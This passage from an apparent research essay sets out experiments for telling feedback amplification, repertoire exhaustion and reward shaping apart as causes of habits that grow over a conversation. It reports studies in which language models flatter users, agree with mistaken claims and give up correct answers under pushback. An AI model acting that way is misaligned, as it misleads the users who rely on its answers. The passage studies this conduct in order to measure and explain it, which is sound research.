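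### Telling exhaustion from feedback

If exhaustion causes the repetition, a larger repertoire should delay its onset. With independent draws from equally likely items, the repeat rate reaches 50% after about 34 draws if there are 50 items and after about 69 if there are 100. With perfect avoidance, doubling the repertoire also doubles the number of turns before the first repeat. An experimenter could compare a broad subject, such as reasons to visit Portugal, with a narrow one, such as reasons to visit a particular museum. The experimenter would have to measure both repertoires beforehand, since otherwise any early repetition could be explained as the result of a small repertoire.

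Under exhaustion, switching the subject from Lisbon to Oslo should also restore variety, so the repeat rate should fall and the curve should start again. The feedback explanation predicts something similar for a phrase that only makes sense for Lisbon, so the test works better for a habit that could carry over, such as opening every reply with the same sentence. If feedback is the cause, that habit should survive the switch. If the user then returns to Lisbon, exhaustion predicts that the repeats will come straight back, because the old reasons are still used up.

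Kong and colleagues ran a loosely related test by adding unrelated passages to the models' prompts every 30 rounds. The conversations left their usual subjects for a while, then returned to them. This gives exhaustion little support, since models short of material might have taken up the new subjects. But the passages did not stay in the models' stored memory, which makes the return less surprising, and there were only three runs. Kong and colleagues suggest that feedback may explain why their conversations narrowed.

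The clearest difference is that exhaustion depends on how many different items the model has used, while feedback depends on how many copies of one item are in the context. An experimenter could therefore write two conversation histories of equal length and, after each, ask for another reason to visit Lisbon. If the repertoire has 50 reasons, the predictions are as follows.

| Planted history | Exhaustion | Feedback |
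|---|---|---|
| 40 different reasons, once each | Only 10 reasons are left, so the model is close to running out | No single reason has a strong pull |
| One reason, 40 times | 49 reasons are left, so a new one comes easily | The same reason is likely to come again |

A history of forty different reasons also forms a pattern in which every reply is new, and a model that continues the pattern might invent a reason when it would otherwise have repeated one. Forty copies of one reason are so strange that the model might comment on them. A milder version would use ten different reasons and vary the number of copies of one of them from one to five, then fix the number of copies and vary the number of different reasons. Neutral text could keep all the histories the same length.

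### What happens when the material runs out

Exhaustion predicts that a model's behavior will change when it runs out of material, but not how. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for 25 answers to questions that had at most 15, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. Pythia-12B, an open model, almost always gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. Raising the temperature also replaced some repeats with inventions. When the prompt included examples of moving on to a new list, Llama 3 models often changed the subject.

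These models are old and mostly small, so current ones may behave differently. But the results show that the same shortage can lead to repetition, invention or a new subject, depending on the model and the settings. In the self-conversation about climbing, a shortage of things to say might explain why the two copies of GPT-5.2 left the topic of training. It can't explain why they settled on "Grades are local" rather than saying goodbye. Adding that two speakers have less to say to each other once they agree wouldn't help, because that also affects only when they run out.

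The account needs a further assumption to predict how a conversation will end, for example that when the model has nothing new to add, it falls back on whatever reply is most likely. An experimenter could test this by starting conversations on subjects with tiny repertoires, such as the Olympic colors. If the assumption is right, these conversations should reach the same kind of ending within a few turns. If the ending appears only after a long conversation, running out of material is not enough to produce it.

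## Reward shaping and the curve it predicts

A model's replies, including the one it falls back on when it runs out of material, depend on its training. The reward-shaping explanation concerns the part that uses rewards. A standard result describes how far a reward should change the probability of each reply and, with a few assumptions, predicts how the resulting habit should vary over a conversation.

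### How a reward changes the probability of a reply

Developers seldom train for reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, meaning the model as it was when reward training began:

average reward − β · (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

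At the optimum, reward − β · ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than another, shifting a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had derived this form years before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

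The number β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model, and it has the same units as the reward. If one reply's reward is β higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e, or about 2.7. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a very small one gives nearly all the probability to the highest-reward reply.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), and every agreeing reply gets 2β more reward than every non-agreeing reply. Training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 0.82 to 1, so the model now agrees about 45% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

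| Chance of agreeing before training | Advantage of β | Advantage of 2β | Advantage of 4β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

A reward advantage of 2β always adds 2 to the log-odds of agreeing, but it changes the percentage most in the middle of the range. Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original chance of agreeing. A model that was almost certain to correct the user therefore changes little unless the reward advantage is very large.

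Shapira and colleagues also had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions from a mistaken user. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. An average over all questions could hide these opposite effects. This selection changes no weights, so it tests which way the reward pushes replies, not the effect of training.

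Only differences in reward between replies to the same context matter. Adding the same amount to every reply's reward multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

Reward shaping is also the name of an older technique that uses extra rewards to guide a learner during training. For example, a robot that has to reach a door could earn a bonus for each step toward it and lose the same amount for each step away. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonuses on every route to the door add up to the same total, so the best route is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that bonuses of this kind never change which behavior is optimal, and that other kinds can. The technique is meant to help the learner without changing what it should ultimately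 do, whereas the reward-shaping explanation is about rewards that do change the model's behavior.

### How a reward for typical text reduces variety

The same formula can explain mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favor the more typical of equally correct replies. They modeled this as a bonus of α times the logarithm of a reply's old probability. With this bonus, the formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

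If α is 2β, the power is 3. Suppose a model has two equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.77 and 0.23. The effect is larger when there are more alternatives. If one joke has a probability of 0.2 and eight others have 0.1 each, cubing and rescaling raises the first to 0.5.

This resembles sampling at a temperature of one third, but over whole replies instead of single tokens. The most typical reply gains the most, even though no rater thinks it is better in any other respect.

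Without the bonus, the formula leaves equally rewarded replies in their original proportions, but real training may change those proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, a small β can push it toward fewer and fewer of the correct answers. A loss of variety after reward training is therefore weak evidence that the reward favored typical text.

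### Training steps and conversation turns

Training steps change a model's weights, while conversation turns change only its context. A habit can grow over one and stay constant over the other.

The simplest prediction follows if the reward advantage depends only on the reply and the user's latest message, and the original model's tendency doesn't change during the conversation. If a user repeats the same mistaken claim at every turn, the model in the earlier example would agree 10% of the time at every turn before reward training and 45% afterwards. As in System C, the rate is flat from turn 1 while the user's input stays the same, and it changes between checkpoints.

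A Pólya urn also has a flat average, but its individual runs diverge. Under the simplest reward-shaping account, the model should be no more likely to agree at turn 2 in runs where it agreed at turn 1 than in other runs. An experimenter can check this by comparing runs that start with the same message.

If training raised the log-odds of agreement at a steady pace, the agreement rate would follow an S-shaped curve across checkpoints while staying flat within every conversation. An S-shaped curve across checkpoints is therefore no evidence of feedback within a conversation.

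Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, report something close to the flat line. They trained a small model on math problems, rewarding it for answering correctly in a single attempt, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that concentrates probability on a few answers, which makes independent draws more likely to match. In the two-joke example, cubing raises the chance that two independent draws match from 52% to 65%, and that chance is the same at every turn. However, the model could also see its earlier answers, so it may have copied them. More informative evidence comes from several other models, in which reinforcement learning reduced the share of distinct answers, for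 instance from 78% to 66% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

### Rewards that depend on the conversation so far

The main problem with the flat-line prediction is that a reward can depend on earlier turns. Raters who read a long argument might prefer a reply that holds firm after the first objection but one that concedes after the fourth. They might also prefer replies that match the conversation's tone. Training on such ratings could teach a model to yield to persistence or to become warmer as the conversation does.

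Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a model to respond to earlier turns. The model saw its failed attempts and a request to try again, and could earn a reward on a later attempt. This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. They also tested a reward that was smaller for later successes and penalized repeated answers. This reward should make a model change its answer from turn to turn.

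A reward of this kind can reproduce the logistic curve. If the original model would agree 2% of the time at every turn, and the reward advantage of agreeing starts at zero and grows by β/2 with each objection, the log-odds of agreeing rise by 0.5 per turn. The agreement rate then reaches 13% at turn 4 and 53% at turn 8. Feedback with r = 0.5 produced the same values, but here the model's earlier replies have no effect.

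More generally, the reward advantage needed for any chosen rate at turn t is

β · (log-odds of the chosen rate − log-odds of the original rate)

Unless one of the rates is exactly 0% or 100%, some reward will always produce the desired curve. How the behavior changes over a conversation can therefore be evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it can't rule out reward shaping in general.

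Rewarding a model for matching the tone of the conversation so far also trains it to match its own earlier replies, since they are part of that tone. The behavior then grows through feedback amplification within the conversation, but the feedback is strong because of the reward. Rewriting the earlier replies would stop the growth but wouldn't show where the feedback came from.

### Comparing checkpoints

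Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore stronger evidence than the shape of a single trajectory. An experimenter can give the same conversation history to a checkpoint from just before reward training and one from just after. Any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the weights. If the habit is equally strong in both, reward training probably did not produce it.

Comparing the two checkpoints at several turns shows whether the gap between them changes over the conversation. If the reward advantage is the same at every turn, the gap should be constant on the log-odds scale. A widening gap suggests that training changed how the model responds to the conversation history.

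The history has to be the same because checkpoints would otherwise give different first answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, therefore wrote the first answer themselves, a one-word verdict on a moral question. The user then either objected or, as a control, made a neutral remark. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B had an average 46% chance of abandoning the verdict after the neutral remark alone, which a test without this control would have counted as yielding.

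Huang and Cai also compared models that different developers had trained from the same base model. In one test, the narrator had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. When the user gave an opposing opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's chat model rose only from 49% to 60%. Both started from the Llama 3.1 base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the later training was responsible.

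Chat format is a common confound because chat models are trained with markers that show who is speaking, and base models may not process these correctly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the chat format, so the first step in their comparison changed both the training and the format. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for every checkpoint. This keeps the format constant, but it differs from the one chat models were trained on, and for a few of them the results matched those from their usual format less closely. Testing checkpoints in both formats, where they can handle both, would show how much the format matters.

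Training can also change how firmly a model holds its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that an answer changes only if the user's influence exceeds the answer's initial lead. Suppose a user's claim lowers the log-odds of the correct answer, relative to the user's answer, by 2 both before and after training. If the correct answer's lead was 1 before training and 3 afterwards, only the earlier model switches to the user's answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the influence directly and compared questions on which the models were equally firm.

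Even a clear difference between checkpoints may not be due to reward, because each stage of post-training can change the data, the training method and the amount of training at once. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example responses can raise or lower the variety of a model's outputs toward that of the examples. An experimenter who compares only a base model and a finished chat model could therefore attribute to reward a change that came from training on examples. Separating the two requires the checkpoints in between. Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy they measured was already present before preference training.

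Retraining from one checkpoint with a single change gives much stronger evidence. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as training with one. Before this stage, the model gave up a correct answer under pressure 12% of the time. The rate rose to 35% after training on pairs in which a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one. Training the same checkpoint on the same pairs with the labels swapped lowered the rate to 0.6%.

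The labels must have caused the difference, because the replies were identical. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward that the pairs imply, so the simplest version of the formula predicts equal and opposite shifts in log-odds. The shifts were about +1.4 and −3.1, which are opposite in sign, as predicted, but not equal in size. The difference in size is not very surprising, since the rates are averages over many questions with different starting points.

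The data also show why the training stage in which a habit appears does not identify its cause. This habit grew during preference training, even though no human rater had chosen the agreeable reply. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of sycophantic yielding in the preference data, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The large model was much more likely to yield than the small one, and preferring its replies seems to have passed on the tendency. The formula treats each context separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so rewards for ordinary single replies can change what it does when a user objects at turn 2.

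## Designing an experiment in which the predictions differ

Feedback, exhaustion and reward training can produce some of the same curves, so all three explanations may fit existing transcripts equally well. The experimenter therefore needs to run new conversations under conditions where the explanations predict different results.

### Strong inference and severe tests

Platt (1964) argued in *Strong Inference* that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because researchers in those fields routinely listed several hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, ran it, and repeated the process with whatever survived. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, biologists asked whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labeled the strands with isotopes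 of different density and found that they separate.

Platt also suggested asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove. Running a model for 30 turns and plotting how repetitive it becomes does badly on the second question, because a rising curve is compatible with all three explanations.

Platt's article was influential, but Davis (2006) notes in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?* that it also drew severe criticism, partly for idealizing the fields it used as examples. In this case, all three explanations can be partly true, so an experiment may not rule out all but one. It can still rule out precise claims about how much each one contributes, such as the claim that a model's earlier replies contribute nothing to the growth.

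An explanation gains little support from passing a test that it would probably have passed even if it were false. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two conditions for a severe test of a claim. The result must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well. For example, a high exam score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if students who haven't almost never score that high. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes a method that is practically guaranteed to agree with the claim as "bad evidence, no test".

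Two experiments on the same models differ in how well they test an explanation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time and often get stuck repeating a phrase. The researchers suspected feedback, in which saying a word makes a model more likely to say it again, so they made recently used words less likely. Together with a second fix, this cut the share of conversations with repetition from 90% to 2.5% in one model. However, a penalty on recent words should reduce repetition whatever its cause, so this was not a severe test of feedback. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before. The more times they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. This is much better evidence for feedback, because the number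 of insertions should have made no difference if recent words had no influence.

### Auxiliary assumptions

An explanation predicts a particular result only when combined with assumptions about the measurements and the setup. Platt describes an experiment that Francis Bacon proposed to test whether the Earth's attraction gives things their weight. If it does, the attraction should weaken with height, and a clock driven by weights should run slower at the top of a tall steeple than a spring clock beside it. But even a pendulum clock would lose only about 1.4 seconds a day at a height of 100 meters, far less than the error of clocks in Bacon's time. If the two clocks had agreed, the most likely reason would have been that they were too crude to show the difference.

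Experiments on language models have the same problem. Suppose an experimenter rewrites a model's earlier replies to remove flattery, and its new replies still become more flattering. Feedback may not be the cause. But the user's messages might still thank the model for its praise, or the model's hidden reasoning might still be in the context. The model that scores the replies might also rate the same sentence as more flattering when it comes late in a conversation.

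Mayo and Cox (2006) raise the general question of how to assign blame correctly for a result that does not fit. In practice, the experimenter can check each assumption separately by removing the thanks, removing the hidden reasoning, and having the scoring model rate single replies in random order without telling it which turn they came from. Platt found this habit of checking assumptions among molecular biologists. One paper he cites begins by listing the ways its conclusions might be invalid, then describes experiments that rule out each one.

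### Choosing which turns to measure

As an illustration, suppose feedback predicts a logistic curve for some habit, and exhaustion predicts an exponential approach to 1, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each turn. Both curves start at 10% and reach 80% at turn 10:

logistic: x(t) = 1 / (1 + 9·e^(−0.358·t))

exponential: x(t) = 1 − 0.9·e^(−0.150·t)

To choose between them, the experimenter runs many conversations and counts how many show the habit at a particular turn. The last column below gives the approximate number of conversations needed for a simple test with 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of rejecting the logistic curve if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the exponential curve is right.

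| Turn | Logistic | Exponential | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 23% | 135 |
| 4 | 32% | 51% | 50 |
| 5 | 40% | 58% | 60 |
| 9 | 74% | 77% | 1,500 |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | No number is enough |
| 15 | 96% | 91% | 135 |

If p is the logistic prediction and q the exponential one, the number needed is

n = (1.96·√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

The squared gap in the denominator matters most. The gap is about six times as wide at turn 5 as at turn 9, so a test at turn 9 requires about 25 times as many conversations.

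The choice of turn also affects how severe the test is. If 24 of 60 conversations show the habit at turn 5, the result matches the logistic curve, and the exponential curve would produce a count that low less than 1% of the time. At turn 9, a count of 44 out of 60 matches the logistic curve equally well, but the exponential curve would produce a count that low about 30% of the time.

Box and Hill published a more general rule in 1967, which *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) explains. The experimenter gives each hypothesis a probability and measures the uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p·log p. Entropy is highest when all the hypotheses are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The rule is to choose the experiment with the largest expected reduction in entropy. Box and Hill maximized an upper bound on this expected reduction, which is easier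 to calculate. If the two curves start out equally probable, their entropy is 1 bit. Measuring one conversation at turn 5 removes about 0.022 bits on average, compared with about 0.0009 at turn 9.

Choosing experiments this way can save a lot of work. Meeter and colleagues simulated a search for one coin that lands heads 45% of the time among others that land heads 50% of the time. With 12 coins, the search took about 6,100 tosses on average when each toss used the coin that currently looked most likely to be the odd one, compared with about 24,200 when picking coins at random.

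The two-curve example assumes that the experimenter knows where each curve starts and how fast it rises. If those values must be estimated from the data, an exponential curve can pass through any value observed at turn 5, so measuring one turn can't distinguish the models. Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) proposed a criterion for this problem, which Dette and Titoff analyze in *Optimal Discrimination Designs* (2009). The experimenter assumes one model is true and chooses the measurement points that make the average squared gap between the models as large as possible, even after the rival is fitted to those points. Dette and Titoff show that the best points are among those where the gap is widest once the rival has been adjusted to minimize its largest gap from the assumed model.

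For the logistic curve above, the closest exponential between turns 0 and 10 starts at about 2% and reaches 72% at turn 10. The two curves differ most at turns 0, 4 and 10, by about 8 percentage points, so the experimenter should measure all three. Because the largest gap was 19 points before the adjustment, the experimenter will need several times as many conversations as the table suggests to detect this smaller one.

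This criterion requires a guess about the true curve, which the experimenter can get from a small pilot study and update as results come in. Dette and Titoff also point out that the best design for telling two models apart often has too few measurement points to estimate all the parameters of the larger one. This is less of a problem for conversations, because a run that reaches turn 10 already includes the earlier turns, and measuring them requires only extra scoring.

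### When different causes produce the same curve

Choosing the right conversation turn doesn't help if two explanations predict the same curve. Platt notes that Bohr's and Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which appears in the formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Even a perfect measurement of the constant would not favor either theory.

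The feedback and reward-training explanations can also make the same prediction, because a model trained to yield to pressure can follow the logistic curve above if the user's pressure rises steadily. A close fit would then be good evidence that concessions follow a logistic curve, but not that feedback is the reason. Mayo (2024) argues in *Response to Ben Recht’s post* that evidence of a genuine effect does not establish a theory just because the theory would explain the effect.

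An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing one suspected cause and leaving the other alone. Both explanations predict that the model will concede in 40% of conversations at turn 5. After that, the user could keep the pressure constant by repeating the same objection. Or the user could keep increasing the pressure while the experimenter rewrites all the model's earlier concessions so that it appears to have held firm. If the model concedes 10% of the time with neither earlier concessions nor rising pressure, the predictions for turn 10 are as follows.

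| Condition after turn 5 | Feedback | Learned response to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure rises, replies unchanged | 80% | 80% |
| Pressure constant, replies unchanged | 80% | 40% |
| Pressure rises, concessions rewritten | About 10% | 80% |

About a dozen conversations would be enough to distinguish 40% from 80% with the same simple test. An intermediate result would suggest that both causes contribute. Platt would probably have approved, since he thought a clear qualitative exclusion is often stronger evidence than a close numerical fit.

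Keeping the pressure constant is difficult because even identical objections could add up if the model responds to how many there have been. A further condition, in which the user stops objecting and makes neutral remarks, would help to rule this out.

The wording of the user's pushback also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short exchanges to eleven models. In some, the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user only questioned the answer. Each exchange had an otherwise identical control without the user's pushback. How much a model yielded to opinions was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to questioning. Compared with the control, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after mild questioning. So if the user switches from one to the other halfway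 through a conversation, the pressure has not stayed constant.

### What each manipulation should do

The table below gives each explanation's predictions for seven manipulations. The reward-shaping column assumes the simplest version, in which the reward depends only on the reply and the latest message. The predictions are derived from the explanations, not from experiments.

| Manipulation | Feedback amplification | Repertoire exhaustion | Reward shaping |
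|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the partner's messages instead of using a live partner | Growth slows if the live partner was echoing the habit | Little change if the messages cover the same material | The habit depends only on the latest scripted message |
| Rewrite earlier replies without the habit but with the same points | Growth stops or reverses | Growth continues | Little change |
| Plant the habit in more of the early replies | Onset comes earlier | Little change if the number of different items is the same | No change |
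| Switch to a new subject | A habit that can carry over survives | Variety returns and the curve restarts | The habit moves to its usual level for the new subject |
| Clear the context | The habit returns to its starting level | The habit returns to its starting level | No change if the next message is the same |
| Swap the partner partway through | Growth slows if the new partner does not echo the habit | Repetition is delayed if the new partner brings new material | The habit changes only if the latest messages do |
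| Give the same history to a different checkpoint | Growth still depends on the earlier replies | Onset changes only if the repertoire does | The habit changes after reward training |

Each manipulation changes something besides its target. Replaying a partner's messages from a recording gives every run the same input, but the partner may ask a question that the model has just answered. A live partner responds sensibly, but its messages vary between runs. Kim and colleagues therefore used both, replaying 40 recorded human conversations and running 40 live sessions with a language model as the partner.

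When an experimenter edits a model's reply, the model can drift back toward what it would normally say. In part of their study, Huang and Zhang replaced a model's usual verdict on a moral question with one it gave less often. Nine of ten models then tended to return to their usual verdict, largely regardless of what the user said next. An experimenter could easily mistake this return for yielding to the user.

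Rewritten replies should also match the originals in length and style, because Huang and Zhang found that filler text with claims of careful thought but no argument gave a verdict much of the protection that a real rationale did. It would help to include a control in which the experimenter rewrites the replies just as heavily but keeps the habit. If the habit shrinks there as well, the rewriting itself is partly responsible.

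Starting the conversation with more examples of the habit may also displace useful content. The experimenter can limit this by keeping the number and length of replies fixed and changing only how many show the habit.

A new subject can change how strong the habit is to begin with, since a model may flatter users more about their poems than about their arithmetic. The experimenter therefore needs fresh conversations on the new subject for comparison. Clearing the context removes the model's replies, the material it has used and the user's earlier pressure together, so it can show that the conversation history matters but can't distinguish feedback from exhaustion.

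A new partner may differ from the old one in style, knowledge and persistence, and so may two different models talking to each other. If the experiment compares two checkpoints, a history written by one will be less natural for the other, which may respond to the unfamiliar style. Running each checkpoint on histories from both would show how much the style affects the responses.

An experimenter can also change the software that runs the model. Kim and colleagues varied how much recent conversation their speech models kept in memory and found that silence and gibberish began later when the memory was longer.

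### Fixing the plan in advance

After seeing the results, an experimenter can often find some turn, threshold or subset of conversations that supports a favorite explanation. Preregistration guards against this by recording the predictions and the analysis before the data come in. The plan should give the curve each explanation predicts, the auxiliary assumptions behind that prediction, and the result that would count against the explanation.

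The plan should specify the threshold for onset, because it affects how far apart the explanations appear to be. In the two-curve example, the logistic curve passes 50% at about turn 6.1 and the exponential curve at about turn 3.9. With a threshold of 75%, the onsets are at turns 9.2 and 8.5, which would be much harder to tell apart. The definition of onset should also ignore brief fluctuations. Kim and colleagues dated the start of prolonged silence to the first of two consecutive minutes with fewer than three words each, so that an ordinary pause would not count.

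The plan should also state which conversations to exclude. Mayo describes clinical trials at Duke University that used a model to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. A student warned that the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that fit the model best. When other researchers kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Dropping "incoherent" transcripts after seeing the curves could bias the results in a similar way, because the habit might be especially common in them.

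Stopping rules matter because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. Mayo (2024) lists "trying and trying again" among the practices that can practically guarantee an impressive-looking effect. Suppose an experimenter tests the results after every 20 conversations, up to 100, and stops as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of conversations in advance and test once.

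Another option is to calculate how much more probable the results are under one curve than under the other, and stop when the ratio reaches 99 to 1. If one curve is right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 99 to 1 in favor of the other is at most 1 in 99, however often the experimenter checks. This limit holds only if both curves are fixed in advance, not refitted as results come in. In the example, this rule would take about 75 conversations on average at turn 5 and about 1,800 at turn 9. Meeter and colleagues used the same threshold in simulations with six hypotheses, and reached the wrong conclusion in 34 of 3,034 runs.

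Rubin (2025) disputes the claim that preregistration makes a test's severity easier to judge. If researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to require it, Rubin argues, nobody knows how often they would do so in repeated experiments, so the true false positive rate is unknown. An experimenter can reduce this problem by writing likely departures into the plan, for example by naming a second scoring method to use if the first method's scores differ too often from human ratings.

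Collecting new data is a better solution when conversations are cheap to run. Huang and Zhang chose their main tests after a first look at the data, so they repeated the comparison of opinions and questioning on 80 new items, with new wordings they had fixed beforehand. Their measure of how much the models' ranking differed between the two kinds of pressure fell from 0.86 to 0.65 but remained clearly above zero.

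### When all three explanations miss

The 99-to-1 rule can lead us to select a candidate even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose the logistic curve predicts a rate of 40% at turn 5 and the exponential curve predicts 58%, but the true rate is 25%. The logistic curve is closer, so the ratio would reach 99 to 1 in its favor after about 27 conversations on average, much sooner than if the logistic curve were right.

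Atkinson (1970), in *Tests for Discrimination Between Models*, points out that Box and Hill's approach assumes one of the models is true, and that whether the better model is adequate is a separate question. Henson, Box and Stewart (1996), in *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models*, accordingly give formulas for both the probability and adequacy of rival models. Here, a direct check would show that the logistic curve is inadequate, because if it were right, a count as far from the expected 40 out of 100 as 25 would occur less than 1% of the time.

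When no explanation fits the results, the experimenter should first recheck the assumptions that all the predictions share, such as that the scoring is reliable and that the software has not summarized the context.

If the assumptions hold, a mixture of explanations may fit better than any single one. Atkinson notes that a combination of two formulas can describe the data significantly better than either formula alone. But choosing the mixture's proportions to match the data does not test it severely. The experimenter should then use the mixture to predict something new, such as how far the rate will fall after the model's concessions are rewritten, and test that prediction in fresh conversations.

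If the mixture also fails, the habit probably has some other cause, and the pattern of failures may help identify it. For example, if the habit stops growing when the user's messages become neutral but keeps growing when the experimenter rewrites the model's replies, the model may be imitating the user's tone. The experimenter could test this by having the user make the same objections in a different tone.

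## Measuring a trajectory and fitting a curve to it

After running the conversations, the experimenter has a score for each turn of each run. Fitting a curve to the average score at each turn can mislead, because the average can look unlike any of the runs, and the scale, the scorer or the arithmetic can produce features that don't come from the model.

### Averages that hide sudden changes

Suppose a model starts without flattery and has a 15% chance per turn of switching to flattery in every reply from then on. Each run jumps once from 0% to 100%, but the average across runs rises smoothly, from 15% at turn 1 to 28% at turn 2, 56% at turn 5 and 80% at turn 10. Each turn closes 15% of the remaining gap to 100%. An experimenter who saw only the average might conclude that flattery builds up gradually in each conversation, through damped feedback or exhaustion.

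Psychologists who study learning have long known that an average curve can misrepresent the individual curves behind it. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's 1956 warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. If each person discovers a rule suddenly but at a different time, the group appears to learn it gradually. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) looked at individual animals in several standard learning experiments and found mostly abrupt changes behind the gradual group curves. *Slow or sudden*, a review, attributes the view that this kind of learning is slow partly to such averaging.

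Individual curves can also have more structure than a single jump. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 curves from people practicing cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several connected pieces fit these curves better than the single smooth curve seen in averages. Performance usually dropped briefly where one piece met the next, then improved beyond its earlier level.

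The simplest remedy is to plot some individual runs. An experimenter can also line the runs up by onset, so that turn 0 is when each run first showed the behavior, and then average them. But this can create a jump where none exists. If a model flatters at random in 20% of its replies, the aligned average will be 0% before onset, 100% at onset and 20% afterwards because of how the experimenter defined onset. One solution is to find the onset with one judge's scores and plot another judge's, provided the two judges make different errors and onset requires more than a single flattering reply.

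### Hazards and mixtures

For an event that happens at most once per run, such as first giving up a correct answer, it is often better to study the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens at a given turn if it has not happened before. Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn up to a given point gives the share of runs that reach that point without the event, known as the Kaplan-Meier survival curve. If the hazard is constant, a model that has kept its correct answer so far is as likely to give it up at turn 10 as at turn 1.

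The hazard can fall even when the model isn't becoming more resistant. Suppose an experimenter asks 1,000 questions, and the model has a constant 40% chance per turn of giving up its answer on half of them and a constant 5% chance on the other half. The overall hazard falls because the model gives up its answers to the first half faster, so the second half makes up a growing share of the questions that remain.

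| Turn | Fragile answers left | Firm answers left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 300 | 475 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 180 | 451 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 108 | 429 | 0.120 |

The pooled hazard falls to about 0.056 by turn 10 because the fragile answers drop out first. Pooling also changes the shape of other curves. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* analyzes averages of exponential learning curves with different rates, and such an average is not exponential.

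An experimenter can check for a mixture by running each question many times and estimating its hazard separately. In this example, each question's hazard would be flat. If the hazard falls within single questions, the conversation may be changing the model's behavior. A rising pooled hazard is more informative. Mixing questions with constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall, so if it rises, the hazard must be rising for at least some of the questions.

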